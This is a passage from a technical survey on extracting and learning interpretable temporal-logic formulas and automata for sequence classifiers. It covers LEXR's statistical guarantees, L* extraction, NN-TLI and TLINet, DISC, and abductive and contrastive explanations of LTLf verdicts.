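The first inequality uses the fact that 1−ε ≤ e^{−ε}, and the second follows from the definition of rᵢ. LEXR returns a bad formula only if this happens in some round, and the probabilities for all rounds add up to at most δ(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = δ. The batches have to grow because every round is another chance to accept a bad formula. With 60 sequences in every round, the probability of accepting one in a single round could be nearly 5%, which is the limit for the whole run. The sequences must also be new each time, because the learner has already fitted its proposal to earlier counterexamples.

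The proof applies only if the loop stops with a clean batch, which may never happen. If the network has learned a rule that LTLf cannot express, such as one that counts modulo two, there may be no formula with an error below ε. When the time limit runs out, LEXR returns the learner's last proposal without the guarantee.

Ghosh and Neider give a weaker bound for that case. If the last batch of r sequences contained k counterexamples, they bound the chance of wrongly accepting the formula by C(r,k)·e^{−ε(r−k)}, where C(r,k) is the number of ways to choose k sequences out of r. In round 10, one counterexample gives about 0.01, but two give more than 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. They report that such values occurred in their experiments. The bound is looser than necessary. If the true error were 5%, the exact probability of at most two counterexamples among 199 sequences would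 be about 0.2%. A run that almost succeeds can therefore still support a useful statistical claim about its last formula.

The guarantee also applies only to sequences drawn from D, which can make it nearly uninformative. If the network rejects fewer than 5% of the sequences in D, the formula "true" meets the requirement for the query "true", although it describes none of the rejections. This is a serious problem for anomaly detectors, which reject few inputs by design. The same problem arises when few sequences satisfy the query, because "false" is then an acceptable answer whatever the network does on those sequences. Among uniformly random sequences of ten steps over three symbols, only one in 59,049 satisfies G a. The proof works for any distribution, so a user could draw only sequences that satisfy the query, or include many that the network rejects, but the 5% would then apply to that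 selection rather than to the sequences the network receives in use.

### Extracting an automaton instead

Before LEXR, researchers mostly explained recurrent networks by extracting a DFA, usually with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns from a "teacher" that answers membership queries (whether the teacher accepts a given sequence) and equivalence queries (whether a proposed automaton is correct). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher returns a counterexample.

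L* records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning of a sequence and a column for each possible ending. It treats two beginnings as leading to the same state if their rows are identical. For a network that accepts every sequence containing an "a", the empty beginning and "b" have identical rows, as do "a" and "ab", but the two pairs differ from each other. L* therefore correctly proposes an automaton with two states.

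Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, while L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states. L* is faster because it can query any sequence, whereas LEXR's learner can use only the counterexamples it receives.

A network can answer membership queries directly, but equivalence queries are generally intractable. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) approximated them by dividing the space of the network's internal vectors into finitely many regions and treating each region as a state. This produces a second automaton to compare with the one from L*. When the two conflict, either L* receives a counterexample or the method splits a region. Mayr and Yovine replaced this comparison with random batches of the size given above, and LEXR uses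 their verifier.

### What LEXR found

Ghosh and Neider trained six small recurrent networks. Three learned the artificial rules F a, F(a ∧ X b) and G(a → X b), and the others learned to recognise balanced parentheses, valid email addresses and the messages of a simple communication protocol. All six scored above 99.9% on their test sets. For each query, the researchers ran LEXR and a modified version of Mayr and Yovine's method 250 times, with a limit of 400 seconds per run. They measured accuracy as the share of separate sequences that an explanation classified correctly, which meant agreeing with the network on sequences inside the query and rejecting all others. The table gives averages for some of the queries.

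| Network's rule | Query | Formula returned | Formula's accuracy and time | DFA's states | DFA's accuracy and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | true | F a | 100%, 3.1 s | 2.0 | 100%, 0.3 s |
| F a | false | false | 100%, 0.9 s | 80.9 | 44.7%, timeout |
| F a | F b | F a ∧ F b | 100%, 13.5 s | 27.3 | 98.5%, 218 s |
| F(a ∧ X b) | true | F(a ∧ X b) | 100%, 16.0 s | 3.0 | 100%, 0.4 s |
| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | (F X b) ∧ (a U ¬X b) | 56.9%, timeout | 43.7 | 99.0%, 382 s |

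LEXR does best with the query F b on the F a network, where it returned F a ∧ F b, which exactly describes how an ideal network would behave inside the query. The learner took 11.1 of the 13.5 seconds. The verifier drew about 1,400 sequences, roughly as many as ten full rounds require.

The method reaches its limits quickly, as the last row shows. The expected answer, F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has eight subformulas, but LEXR ran out of time at about seven subformulas and returned a formula barely better than chance. The automaton was much larger but described the network almost perfectly.

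The size comparison somewhat favors LEXR, because the extracted automata were far larger than necessary. A DFA needs only four states to check F a ∧ F b. For the query "false", every membership query should return "reject", so L* should immediately propose an automaton with one rejecting state. Its average of 81 states there suggests a fault in the modified implementation rather than a weakness of automata. In other cases, the extra states may reflect rare mistakes by the network, since L* treats every answer as exact. When the rule was simple and the query was "true", L* was at least about ten times as fast as LEXR, and its automata had two or three states.

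Results on the more realistic networks were mixed. On the communication protocol, the two methods were about equally accurate for five of ten queries, and the automata were more accurate for the other five. On the email network, the automata were also more accurate for several queries, but they averaged more than 100 states for those queries.

For the network trained on parentheses, LEXR's explanations were 100% accurate on nine of twelve queries. These nine are useful sanity checks, but they show nothing about how the network matches parentheses. For six of them, the right answer was "false", because two of the queries exclude every sequence and the other four allow only unbalanced ones, such as sequences that start with a right parenthesis. For the other three, the answer amounted to saying that the network accepts sequences without any parentheses.

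The three remaining queries concerned sequences with matched parentheses. LEXR timed out on all of them, with an average accuracy of 54%. For the query "true", no LTLf formula can express the intended rule exactly, because not even a finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses of unlimited depth. A larger formula might still have described the network well on sequences of moderate length. The extracted automata were more accurate on these three queries and had 44 or more states on average.

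### Finding a mistake that the test set missed

The network trained on G(a → X b) should accept a sequence only if b directly follows every a. It had scored above 99.9% on roughly 1,200 test sequences. When Ghosh and Neider ran LEXR on it with the query "true", LEXR returned G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)) instead of the training rule they expected. LEXR's verifier had found a 34-symbol sequence, beginning a, b, c, a, b, a, c, b, that the network accepted even though c follows the third a.

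The formula describes what the network had apparently learned. With one symbol per step, it is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), meaning that every a is followed by any number of c's and then a b. The 34-symbol sequence breaks the training rule but satisfies this one. Although both versions have seven subformulas, most people would find the second much clearer. The solver returns whichever smallest formula it finds first. Neider and Gavran's algorithm can produce further formulas that fit the same examples, so a user could ask for several and choose the most readable.

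Anyone can verify the counterexample by running the network on the sequence and confirming that it breaks the rule, without relying on any distribution or probability. The formula, however, is a statistical claim about what the network does in general.

A few hundred random sequences exposed a mistake that a larger test set had not. If the network made fewer than one mistake in a thousand, a batch of 199 sequences would contain one less than a fifth of the time. The reported formula was typical of 250 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation. LEXR probably drew its sequences from a different distribution than the test set, one in which c's between an a and its b were more common. If so, LEXR might well have certified the intended rule had it used the test set's distribution.

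The email network gave a similar result. It had scored 99.97% on about 3,800 test sequences, yet it accepted some addresses that start with a digit and a few with two @ signs, though its rule forbids both. For addresses starting with a digit, the correct formula would have been "false" if the network had learned its rule. LEXR returned a formula that requires only that the symbol at step 5 be a dot. This is a poor description because it also covers many addresses that start with a letter, which are outside the query. The formula presumably fitted the few counterexamples the learner had received. Users who get a strange formula from LEXR should therefore look at the counterexamples before interpreting it.

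### Faster and more tolerant learners

Since 2020, most progress relevant to LEXR has been in learning formulas from examples. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) explains that general-purpose SAT solvers are not optimised for this task. Newer tools therefore search the space of formulas directly. Scarlet (2022) restricts the search to formulas of certain shapes. A 2024 tool by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger runs the search in parallel on graphics processors.

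*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool called Bolt, which first enumerates formulas up to a size of about eight. For each formula, it stores one bit for every step of every trace, recording whether the formula is true there. Bolt can then evaluate new formulas quickly from the stored bits. For example, it gets the bits for X φ by shifting those for φ by one place. If two formulas have the same bits throughout, Bolt keeps only one.

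If none of these formulas separates the examples, Bolt combines them using only "and" and "or". It then needs to store only one bit per trace, the formula's value at step 0, which saves a lot of memory. A solution of this form exists exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, some formula in the collection is true on the positive one and false on the negative one. Bolt keeps only the most promising combinations of each size and splits the examples into smaller groups if it gets stuck, so it no longer guarantees the smallest formula.

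With a limit of 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 learning tasks and Scarlet solved 11,468. Bathie and colleagues report that Bolt was more than 100 times as fast as the previous state of the art on over 70% of the tasks, and that its formulas were no larger in 98% of cases. The graphics-processor tool could not process traces of 64 steps or more, but on the 11,038 tasks it could handle, it solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259.

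A tool like Bolt could replace LEXR's learner without weakening the PAC guarantee, because the proof relies only on the verifier's random batches and doesn't require the formula to be minimal. It would probably find the eight-part formula that LEXR missed. It might also need more rounds, because larger formulas can fit the examples without generalising. A faster learner would not help with rules that LTLf cannot express.

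A strict SAT-based learner has to fit every example, so one wrong label in noisy data can force it to return a much larger formula. Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, point out that such a method fails if no formula of the permitted size separates the examples perfectly. A later version of the SAT approach allows a chosen share of the labels to be wrong.

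*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the labels are right but faulty sensors have altered the traces. For each recorded trace, the method considers every trace that differs from it in at most k truth values. The formula must fit at least one of these, though a permitted share of the recorded traces can be exceptions. On ten small problems with known answers, the method recovered none of the original formulas exactly. For a rule saying that air conditioning must come on one step after a room is hot and occupied, it learned in three of four cases that the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied. This reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. The learned formulas were still often closer to the originals than those of the older learner, which frequently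 lost the temporal structure altogether.

Neither kind of noise arises in LEXR, because the verifier generates the sequences and labels them by running the network. A tolerant learner could still be useful there, since it could ignore a few odd decisions by the network and return a simpler formula for the rest. The verifier would then need a new stopping rule, because it currently continues until a batch contains no counterexample.

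### From recurrent networks to transformers

Transformers, which process all steps of a sequence together instead of updating a state at each step, have replaced recurrent networks in many applications. LEXR needs only accept-or-reject answers, so its algorithm and proof apply to transformers unchanged. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, proved that transformers of one idealised type can compute exactly the rules that LTL can express. In these transformers, each step attends to exactly one other step, on a fixed side of it, and receives no information about its position. Transformers used in practice spread their attention over many steps and have position information, so the result does not apply to them directly.

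A translation of a transformer into logic might not be readable. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, note that such translations usually produce one formula for every dimension of the transformer's internal vectors, and these dimensions seldom mean anything on their own. İsık, Aydin Gol and Cinbis (2024), in *Learning to Estimate System Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic*, instead train a transformer to write LTL formulas for given traces, so the network replaces the learner and is not itself explained.

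Attempts to extract rules from trained transformers have mostly produced automata or programs. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, treat the transformer's final summary vector for each prefix of a sequence as the state of a recurrent network and apply L*. According to Adriaensen and Maene, this requires training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the extracted automaton describes that network.

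Adriaensen and Maene skip this step and apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the transformer's own vectors. They extract Moore machines, automata whose states can have any labels, not only "accept" and "reject". For five of the seven rules they tested, the method returned the correct machine for all three transformers trained on the rule.

The rule "the number of ones is odd" shows how this can go wrong. The transformers, trained on sequences of length 32, were right only 46% of the time near the end of sequences of length 100. For two of the three transformers, the method still returned the correct machine for the rule within a quarter of a second, presumably because it had compared the machine with the transformer only on short sequences, which the transformers handled correctly. On average, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only about 50% of the late predictions.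 An engineer who saw only the extracted machine would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. Random batches that included long sequences, as in LEXR, would very probably have exposed the difference.

In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on sequences that obey a rule, as engineers train anomaly detectors only on normal data. For the rule "every symbol is a one", the transformers got every late prediction in the test wrong. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly and showed the cause of the errors, which was a missing state that a correct machine enters after the first zero and never leaves. The transformers had not learned this state because no training sequence contained a zero.

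Huang and colleagues extract short programs in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first translate the network into a very long program that computes the same outputs, provided that a linear step can replace a normalisation step. They then remove every part that has little effect on the outputs. For a small transformer trained to find the most frequent character in a string, this reduced about 16 million lines to three. They count an extraction as successful if the short program matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of random inputs. This is an empirical test, not a proof, and it allows up to 10% error, compared with 5% for LEXR.

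The method succeeded for 9 of the 14 finite-state languages on which the transformers generalised to sequences longer than those in training, and failed for all three on which they did not. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as information about the network, since a network that relies on many special cases may not contain a short program to extract. A failure is not conclusive, however, because the method also failed for five networks that did generalise.

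## Training a classifier whose decision rule is a formula or an automaton

A formula extracted from a trained network may disagree with the network, and we don't know how often. Training a formula or automaton as the classifier avoids this problem, because people can read the actual decision rule. Researchers have done this in two main ways. For sensor signals, they build neural networks whose parts correspond to the parts of an STL formula. For sequences of symbols, they use a solver to search for a small automaton.

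### The robustness of a signal

Neural networks learn through many small changes to their parameters, each of which slightly reduces the error. A true-or-false verdict gives this process nothing to work with, because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the verdict as it was. The robustness value of an STL formula does respond to such changes. Its sign gives the verdict and its size gives the margin. For a signal x at time t, the value follows from these rules:

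- The robustness of x > c is x(t) − c.
- Negation reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G_[a,b] φ takes the smallest value of φ between t+a and t+b, and F_[a,b] φ takes the largest.

For the signal 3, 5, 4, the values of x − 2 are 1, 3 and 2, so "always x > 2" has robustness 1, the smallest of the three. The values of x − 4.5 are −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so "eventually x > 4.5" has robustness 0.5, the largest of the three. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives the smaller robustness, 0.5. "Always x > 3.5" has robustness −0.5, which is negative, so the signal violates it.

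The value also gives a level of noise that cannot change the result. If every reading changes by less than 0.5, the signal still satisfies "eventually x > 4.5". The value is harder to interpret when a formula mixes units. If a pressure is 2 bar above its threshold and a valve position is 0.05 above its own, "and" returns the smaller value, 0.05, although the valve may not be closer to its threshold in practice.

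### NN-TLI, layer by layer

In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) built a four-layer network called NN-TLI that computes the robustness of an STL formula. Training adjusts the formula's thresholds, time windows and logical structure together.

Each unit in the first layer compares one coordinate of the signal with a learned threshold, as in y > 23.37. It outputs the robustness of this comparison at every time step.

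Each unit in the second layer applies "eventually" or "always" to a comparison over a learned window from t₁ to t₂. A window with sharp ends would again give training no useful gradient, because each time step is either inside or outside it. NN-TLI therefore gives steps inside the window a weight of 1 and reduces the weight to 0 over a short distance η beyond each end. With t₁ = 4.5 and η = 1, step 5 has weight 1, step 4 has weight 0.5 and step 3 has weight 0. Moving t₁ slightly changes the weight of step 4, so training can shift the window. Each window needs only two parameters, however long the signal is.

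The last two layers combine the results into a formula in DNF, using a table of zeros and ones with a column for each temporal subformula and a row for each alternative. For example, the rows 11000, 01110 and 00000 stand for (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄), and the all-zero row is ignored. During training, each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that the network rounds before use. The training procedure ignores the rounding when it computes how to update the number.

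The minimum and maximum also make training difficult, because each depends on a single time step and training would adjust the network only through that step. The usual remedy replaces the maximum with a weighted average that gives larger values more weight, but this average can have the wrong sign. Li and colleagues give the example of the signal 2, 1.1, 1, 0, −1 and the formula F_[1,4](x > 1). The differences inside the window are 0.1, 0, −1 and −2, so the true robustness is their maximum, 0.1. The weighted average is about −0.20, which would wrongly mark the formula as violated.

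NN-TLI first divides the values by the size of the largest one and multiplies them by a constant h. With h = 1, the example becomes 1, 0, −10 and −20. The two large negative values then have almost no weight, and the weighted average of the original values is about 0.07, which has the right sign. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always right if h·e^{βh} > l/(eβ), where l is the signal length and β controls how strongly the average favours large values. With β = 1 and l = 60, h = 3 is more than enough. This guarantees that the network's classification agrees with its formula, but not that the formula describes the classes correctly.

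Training minimises the loss e^{−yρ}, where ρ is the formula's robustness and y is the signal's label, 1 or −1. For a positive example, the loss is about 0.61 at robustness 0.5 and 1.65 at −0.5. After training, a simplification step changes the 1s in the table to 0s one at a time and keeps each change that leaves the error rate unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested NN-TLI on vessel tracks near a harbour. Normal vessels sail in from the open sea and go straight to the harbour, while abnormal ones veer towards an island or turn back. In 12 seconds, the network learned

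G_[9,14](y > 23.37) ∧ F_[60,60](x < 27.96),

which classified every track correctly. It requires a vessel to keep away from the island from step 9 to step 14 and to be in the harbour at step 60. A version with the ordinary weighted average misclassified 0.75% of tracks. An older method based on boosted decision trees took 33 minutes and misclassified 1%.

### Nested formulas and more than two classes

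NN-TLI cannot nest temporal operators, so it cannot directly express a repeating pattern. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *TLINet*, whose temporal and logical layers can be stacked in different orders. TLINet also learns which operator each unit applies. A unit computes κ·max(κr), where r is the list of robustness values and κ is a learned sign. This is the maximum of r if κ = 1 and the minimum if κ = −1, so changing κ switches the unit between "eventually" and "always", or between "or" and "and".

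TLINet can decide which subformulas to combine by giving each one a probability of being included and computing the expected maximum robustness. For two subformulas with robustness 2 and 1, each included with probability 0.5, the expected maximum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. A penalty on intermediate probabilities pushes them towards 0 or 1, the only values at which the result corresponds to a definite formula.

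In one experiment, the network had to separate waves with a period of 20 steps from waves with a period of 40. In one of five runs it learned G_[0,31] F_[8,20](y < −0.08). A wave with the shorter period stays positive for only about ten steps at a time, so it must dip below zero within any 13 steps, whereas the slower wave can stay positive for about 20. None of the five learned formulas misclassified any clean signals, and on average they misclassified 0.9% of noisy ones. Training took just under four minutes per run.

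Three TLINets of increasing size classified the vessel tracks without error after 27, 103 and 129 seconds of training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, also made no errors and took 19 seconds. For small problems like this, learning a readable rule took little extra time and did not lower the measured accuracy.

*Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (Li and Tron, 2024) extends NN-TLI to several classes by learning one formula per attribute. For the vessels, the attributes are "reaches the harbour" and "reaches the island". A vessel with only the first attribute is normal, one with both has passed through the island, and one with neither has returned to sea. The classifier compares the robustness values with the pattern of signs expected for each class. If the robustness is 2 for the harbour and −0.5 for the island, the normal class has no mismatch, the class that requires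 both attributes has a mismatch of 0.5, and the class that requires neither has a mismatch of 2.

Learning the two attributes took about 16 seconds, compared with 24 for learning a separate formula for each class. On 5,000 artificial trajectories in five classes, the network took 64 seconds, a recurrent network took 67, and a decision-tree method that also produces STL formulas took 3,398. None of the three made any errors. The tree method slows down as the data grow because it goes through all the examples to choose each split.

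Walke and colleagues' Neural LTLf, the method behind the specialised operator mentioned earlier, takes a similar approach to event traces. It trains a recurrent filter designed to cover the temporal operators of LTLf, then rounds the filter's activations and extracts a formula from the resulting truth table. In tests on randomly generated formulas, it handled larger formulas than earlier learners and remained accurate on noisy data.

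### STELLE: a library of formulas with a neural network on top

*Guided by Stars* (2025) introduced STELLE, which combines logic and neural networks more loosely. It describes each signal using a fixed library of STL formulas, but a small neural network makes the decision.

To build the library, the method generates random formulas of limited size and computes their robustness on a fixed set of signals. It keeps a formula only if its robustness values differ enough from those of the formulas already chosen. The library therefore covers many kinds of behaviour, and the method prefers shorter formulas to longer ones that behave similarly.

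For a new signal, STELLE computes two numbers for each formula. The first measures how closely the signal matches the formula, using the formula's robustness on random reference signals. The second measures how unusual the signal's robustness would be in a competing class. If the signal's robustness is 2, and signals in the other class average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the second number is 3. STELLE multiplies the two numbers and passes the products for all formulas and classes to the neural network.

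To explain a prediction, STELLE estimates how much each formula contributed and keeps the most relevant ones. It then adjusts their thresholds, simplifies them and joins them with "and". One explanation from a hand-gesture dataset is F_[30,40](x₁ ≥ 2.156), which means the second sensor channel is at least 2.156 at some point between steps 30 and 40. To explain a whole class, STELLE selects a small set of these explanations that together cover the class's training signals and joins them with "or".

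STELLE's accuracy is mixed, though the paper calls it competitive. Over ten public datasets it averaged 64%, compared with 69% for the neural network TapNet and 79% for HIVE-COTE 2.0, a large ensemble among the strongest baselines. On recordings of body motion and epilepsy it scored 94 to 96%, within a few points of the others. On a task with four concentrations of ethanol it scored 32%, while the best baseline scored 82% and guessing would give about 25%.

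The explanations were evaluated on only three datasets, chosen because the analysis ran fastest on them. The table gives the network's accuracy and the quality of its class-level formulas. Recall is the share of a class's signals that its formula accepts, and specificity is the share of other signals that the formula rejects.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Symbols per class formula |
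|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 96% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 30 |
| ERing | 84% | 66.7% | 98.7% | 9 |
| Epilepsy | 94% | 74.6% | 93.9% | 102 |

The class formulas rarely accept signals from the wrong class, but they miss between a quarter and a half of the signals they should describe. On BasicMotions, the network classifies 96% of signals correctly while its formulas recognise only half, so the formulas leave out much of what the network uses. A formula with 102 symbols is also probably hard to read.

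Explanations of single predictions were shorter, averaging 4 to 9 symbols for correct predictions. They separated the explained signal perfectly from the training signals of other classes. This separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because STELLE tunes the thresholds to achieve it and the experiment used settings that favoured it over simplicity. Since the formulas do not make the decision, a user must still ask whether they reflect how the classifier made it, a question that training a formula directly was supposed to remove.

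### Automata learned from labelled sequences

DISC, a system by Shvo and colleagues, learns one automaton for each class. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, which finds the best values for variables under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers.

DISC first merges the training sequences into a prefix tree, with one node for each distinct prefix. The solver then assigns each node to a state of the automaton, and two nodes in the same state must move to the same next state on the same symbol. The objective adds a penalty whenever the prediction at a node conflicts with the label of a sequence that passes through it. Because these penalties apply at every prefix, the objective favours automata that reach the correct classification early.

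An automaton with enough states could memorise the training data, including its errors. DISC prevents this by limiting the number of states and penalising transitions between different states. It also provides an accepting and a rejecting state that a sequence can never leave, and favours automata in which sequences reach these states. The table shows the percentage of sequences classified correctly by DISC, an LSTM, and an automaton learner that only maximises training accuracy.

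| Dataset | Average length | DISC | LSTM | Accuracy-only automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED, household tasks | 7.5 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| MIT-AR, activities at home | 9.3 | 57 | 56 | 36 |
| StarCraft, game agents | 14.8 | 43 | 44 | 38 |
| Crystal Island, game players | 52.9 | 78 | 87 | 46 |
| BootCompleted, malware | 206.0 | 59 | 65 | 69 |
| BatteryLow, malware | 216.2 | 60 | 70 | 73 |

DISC matched the LSTM on the three datasets with short sequences and trailed it by 6 to 10 points on the others. Regularisation made a large difference on noisy data such as MIT-AR and Crystal Island, and DISC's automata were orders of magnitude smaller than the unregularised ones. On malware, however, the larger automata were the most accurate, so preferring small ones reduced accuracy there. A model that ignored the order of events scored 66% on MIT-AR, more than any of the three models, which suggests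 that temporal structure helped little on that small dataset.

The separate automata can give conflicting results, since several may accept the same sequence or all may reject it. DISC therefore treats each result as evidence. If a class's automaton accepts 90% of that class's sequences and 10% of all other sequences, acceptance multiplies the weight of that class by nine and rejection divides it by nine.

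An expert can add a rule to an automaton by combining it with a second automaton that encodes the rule, so that the result accepts only sequences that both accept. The combined automaton always obeys the rule, but the final label may still break it, because DISC chooses the most probable class even when every automaton rejects the sequence. A hard guarantee would require a separate rule for sequences that every automaton rejects.

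### Automata learned without labels

DISC needs labels, which are rarely available in anomaly detection. *Interpretable Anomaly Detection via Discrete Optimization* (Lutz, Wittbold and colleagues, 2023) learns an automaton from unlabelled sequences, a few of which are anomalous. The automaton accepts anomalies and rejects normal sequences.

Without labels, an automaton that accepts everything or nothing would fit the data as well as any other. Lutz and colleagues exclude both by asking the user for a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the number of anomalies. If 9 to 10% of 250 sequences are expected to be anomalies, the automaton must accept between 23 and 25. The method searches for the smallest automaton within the bounds, assuming that a simple rule is more likely to separate anomalies from normal data than to mix them. A second version needs only the lower bound and a fixed number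 of states, and searches for an automaton that accepts as few sequences as possible while meeting that bound.

The solver uses variables that are 0 or 1. One set records the transitions, another the accepting states, and a third the state q that the automaton is in after reading each beginning w of a sequence. For every symbol a, the constraint

x_{w,q} + δ_{q,a,q′} − 1 ≤ x_{wa,q′}

makes these variables describe an actual run. If the automaton is in q after w and has a transition from q to q′ on a, the left side is 1, so the automaton must be in q′ after wa. Further constraints count the accepted sequences. The method tries one state, then two, and so on. If no automaton satisfies the bounds, it eventually reports this. That happens, for example, if the data consist of two identical sequences and the user asks for exactly one anomaly.

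Deciding whether an automaton with n states can satisfy the bounds is NP-complete. The proof of hardness reduces the version with labelled sequences, which is known to be NP-hard, to this problem. For example, given two positive and three negative sequences, the reduction puts four copies of each positive and one copy of each negative into the unlabelled data, and requires exactly eight acceptances. Accepting all three negatives adds only three acceptances, which can't make up for the four lost by rejecting a positive. The automaton must therefore accept both positives and no negatives.

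Even a small automaton can be hard to read if its diagram has many arrows. Lutz and colleagues add optional penalties that favour transitions back to the same state, several symbols sharing one arrow, or a final state for normal sequences that the automaton never leaves once it enters. These penalties can change both the diagram and which sequences the automaton flags. In their example, four settings produced four different detectors from the same data, with no basis in the data for choosing among them.

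They tested the method on household plans from ALFRED, mixing plans for one goal with plans for others in a ratio of nine to one. For each of the seven goals, it found a two-state automaton in at most 152 milliseconds. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.00 for three goals, 0.77 for two, and 0.67 and 0.46 for the other two. Because the bounds keep the number of flagged sequences close to the number of anomalies, a score of 0.46 means roughly half or more of the flagged plans were normal.

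These results relied on bounds taken from the true share of anomalies, which users seldom know. Widening the bounds by up to five percentage points changed the scores for some goals erratically. The researchers suggest that the method sometimes labelled as anomalous an easily recognised group of normal plans that was about the right size. The method is given no information about anomalies except these bounds, so even with exact bounds it could flag a harmless minority.

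### Readable rules that are wrong

The logical form also limits what these classifiers can learn. TLINet has no "until" operator, so "the valve stays closed until the pump stops" would need a separate alternative for each moment the pump might stop. Automata can recognize longer patterns, but Shvo and colleagues report that their automata perform poorly on tasks that require counting or a large memory. Automata also take symbols as input, so someone must first convert sensor readings into a finite set of categories, and poorly chosen categories can hide the differences that matter for classification.

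A rule within these limits can have a perfect score and still be wrong. Consider a vessel that keeps well clear of the island for 20 steps, crosses it at step 30 and is in the harbour from step 50 on. NN-TLI's formula accepts this vessel as normal because it checks the distance to the island only from step 9 to step 14. The three TLINet formulas also accept it. Li and Tron's formula for normal vessels checks from step 7 to step 45 and rejects it. All of these formulas had error rates of zero, so the training and test tracks were not enough to determine which was right.

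Li and Tron's artificial data allow a direct comparison with the intended rules, since they generated the trajectories from known formulas. One rule required a vehicle to enter the region 3 ≤ x ≤ 5, 4 ≤ y ≤ 6 within the first ten steps. In an experiment that used the learned attributes to recognise a class absent from training, again without error, the corresponding formula was

F_[0,3](−0.1 < x < 2.4 ∧ 0.3 < y < 2.4).

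The two regions do not overlap. The network had apparently learned which way the vehicles set off, and a vehicle that started in that direction and then turned away would satisfy the formula while breaking the rule. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mismatch by reading the formula, but it would be much harder to see in the weights of an LSTM. The training objective did not penalize the mismatch because every example was already classified correctly.

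## Finding the events that forced one decision

An operator who receives an alarm usually wants to know which events in the trace caused it. A formula or automaton describes which traces a classifier accepts in general, and even a readable one may not make those events obvious. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives the example of an automaton that accepts bbbbb. The third b alone is enough for acceptance, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in third position. The run suggests instead that the first two b's are responsible, because it reaches an accepting state after two letters and stays there.

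### Sufficient events and reversing changes

Fionda and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for the verdict of an LTLf formula. Both treat a trace as a set of literals, one for each proposition at each step. The literal low₁ means "low" is true at step 1, and ¬deliver₁ means "deliver" is false at the same step.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of literals that guarantees the verdict, so every trace of the same length that shares these literals gets the same verdict. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of literals whose change reverses the verdict when everything else stays the same. In both cases, "minimal" means that no proper subset works, so a trace can have several explanations of different sizes.

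Let π be a trace that violates φ, and let L(π) be its set of literals. A set E ⊆ L(π) is sufficient for the violation if every trace of the same length that contains E violates φ. The abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets E ⊆ L(π) for which some trace of the same length contains L(π) \ E and satisfies φ. For a trace that satisfies φ, the same definitions apply with ¬φ in place of φ.

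### The delivery robot

Fionda and colleagues illustrate the definitions with their delivery robot, which must obey its charging rule and also eventually serve every request:

G(req → F deliver) ∧ G(low → X charge).

The trace has two steps. At step 0 there is a request, and at step 1 there is another request and the battery is low. The robot never delivers or charges. With four propositions and two steps, the trace has eight literals, and it violates the formula for three separate reasons:

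- {low₁}. Strong next is false at the last step, so a low battery there breaks the charging rule. This one literal settles the verdict for all 128 two-step traces that contain it.
- {req₁, ¬deliver₁}. The request at step 1 can only be served at step 1, and the robot does not deliver then.
- {req₀, ¬deliver₀, ¬deliver₁}. The robot does not serve the earlier request at either step.

No other abductive explanation exists, because we can complete any set of literals that contains none of these three to a trace that satisfies the formula. We first make low₁ false, since low₁ is not in the set. If ¬deliver₁ is not in the set, a delivery at step 1 serves both requests. If ¬deliver₁ is in the set, req₁ cannot be, so we can remove the later request. At least one of req₀ and ¬deliver₀ is also not in the set, so we can either remove the earlier request or serve it at step 0.

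The contrastive explanations follow from the abductive ones. A change that reverses the verdict must alter at least one literal in every abductive explanation, because any explanation left intact would still guarantee the violation. The altered literals therefore form a hitting set of the abductive explanations, which is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved for classifiers in general that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. Fionda and colleagues extend this duality to LTLf.

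For the robot, every hitting set must contain low₁ because one of the sets has no other element. Both remaining sets contain ¬deliver₁, so adding it completes one hitting set. A hitting set without ¬deliver₁ needs req₁ and either req₀ or ¬deliver₀. This gives three contrastive explanations, and the table shows the trace that results from each.

| Literals to change | Step 0 afterwards | Step 1 afterwards | Why the formula is now true |
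|---|---|---|---|
| low₁, ¬deliver₁ | req | req, deliver | one delivery serves both requests |
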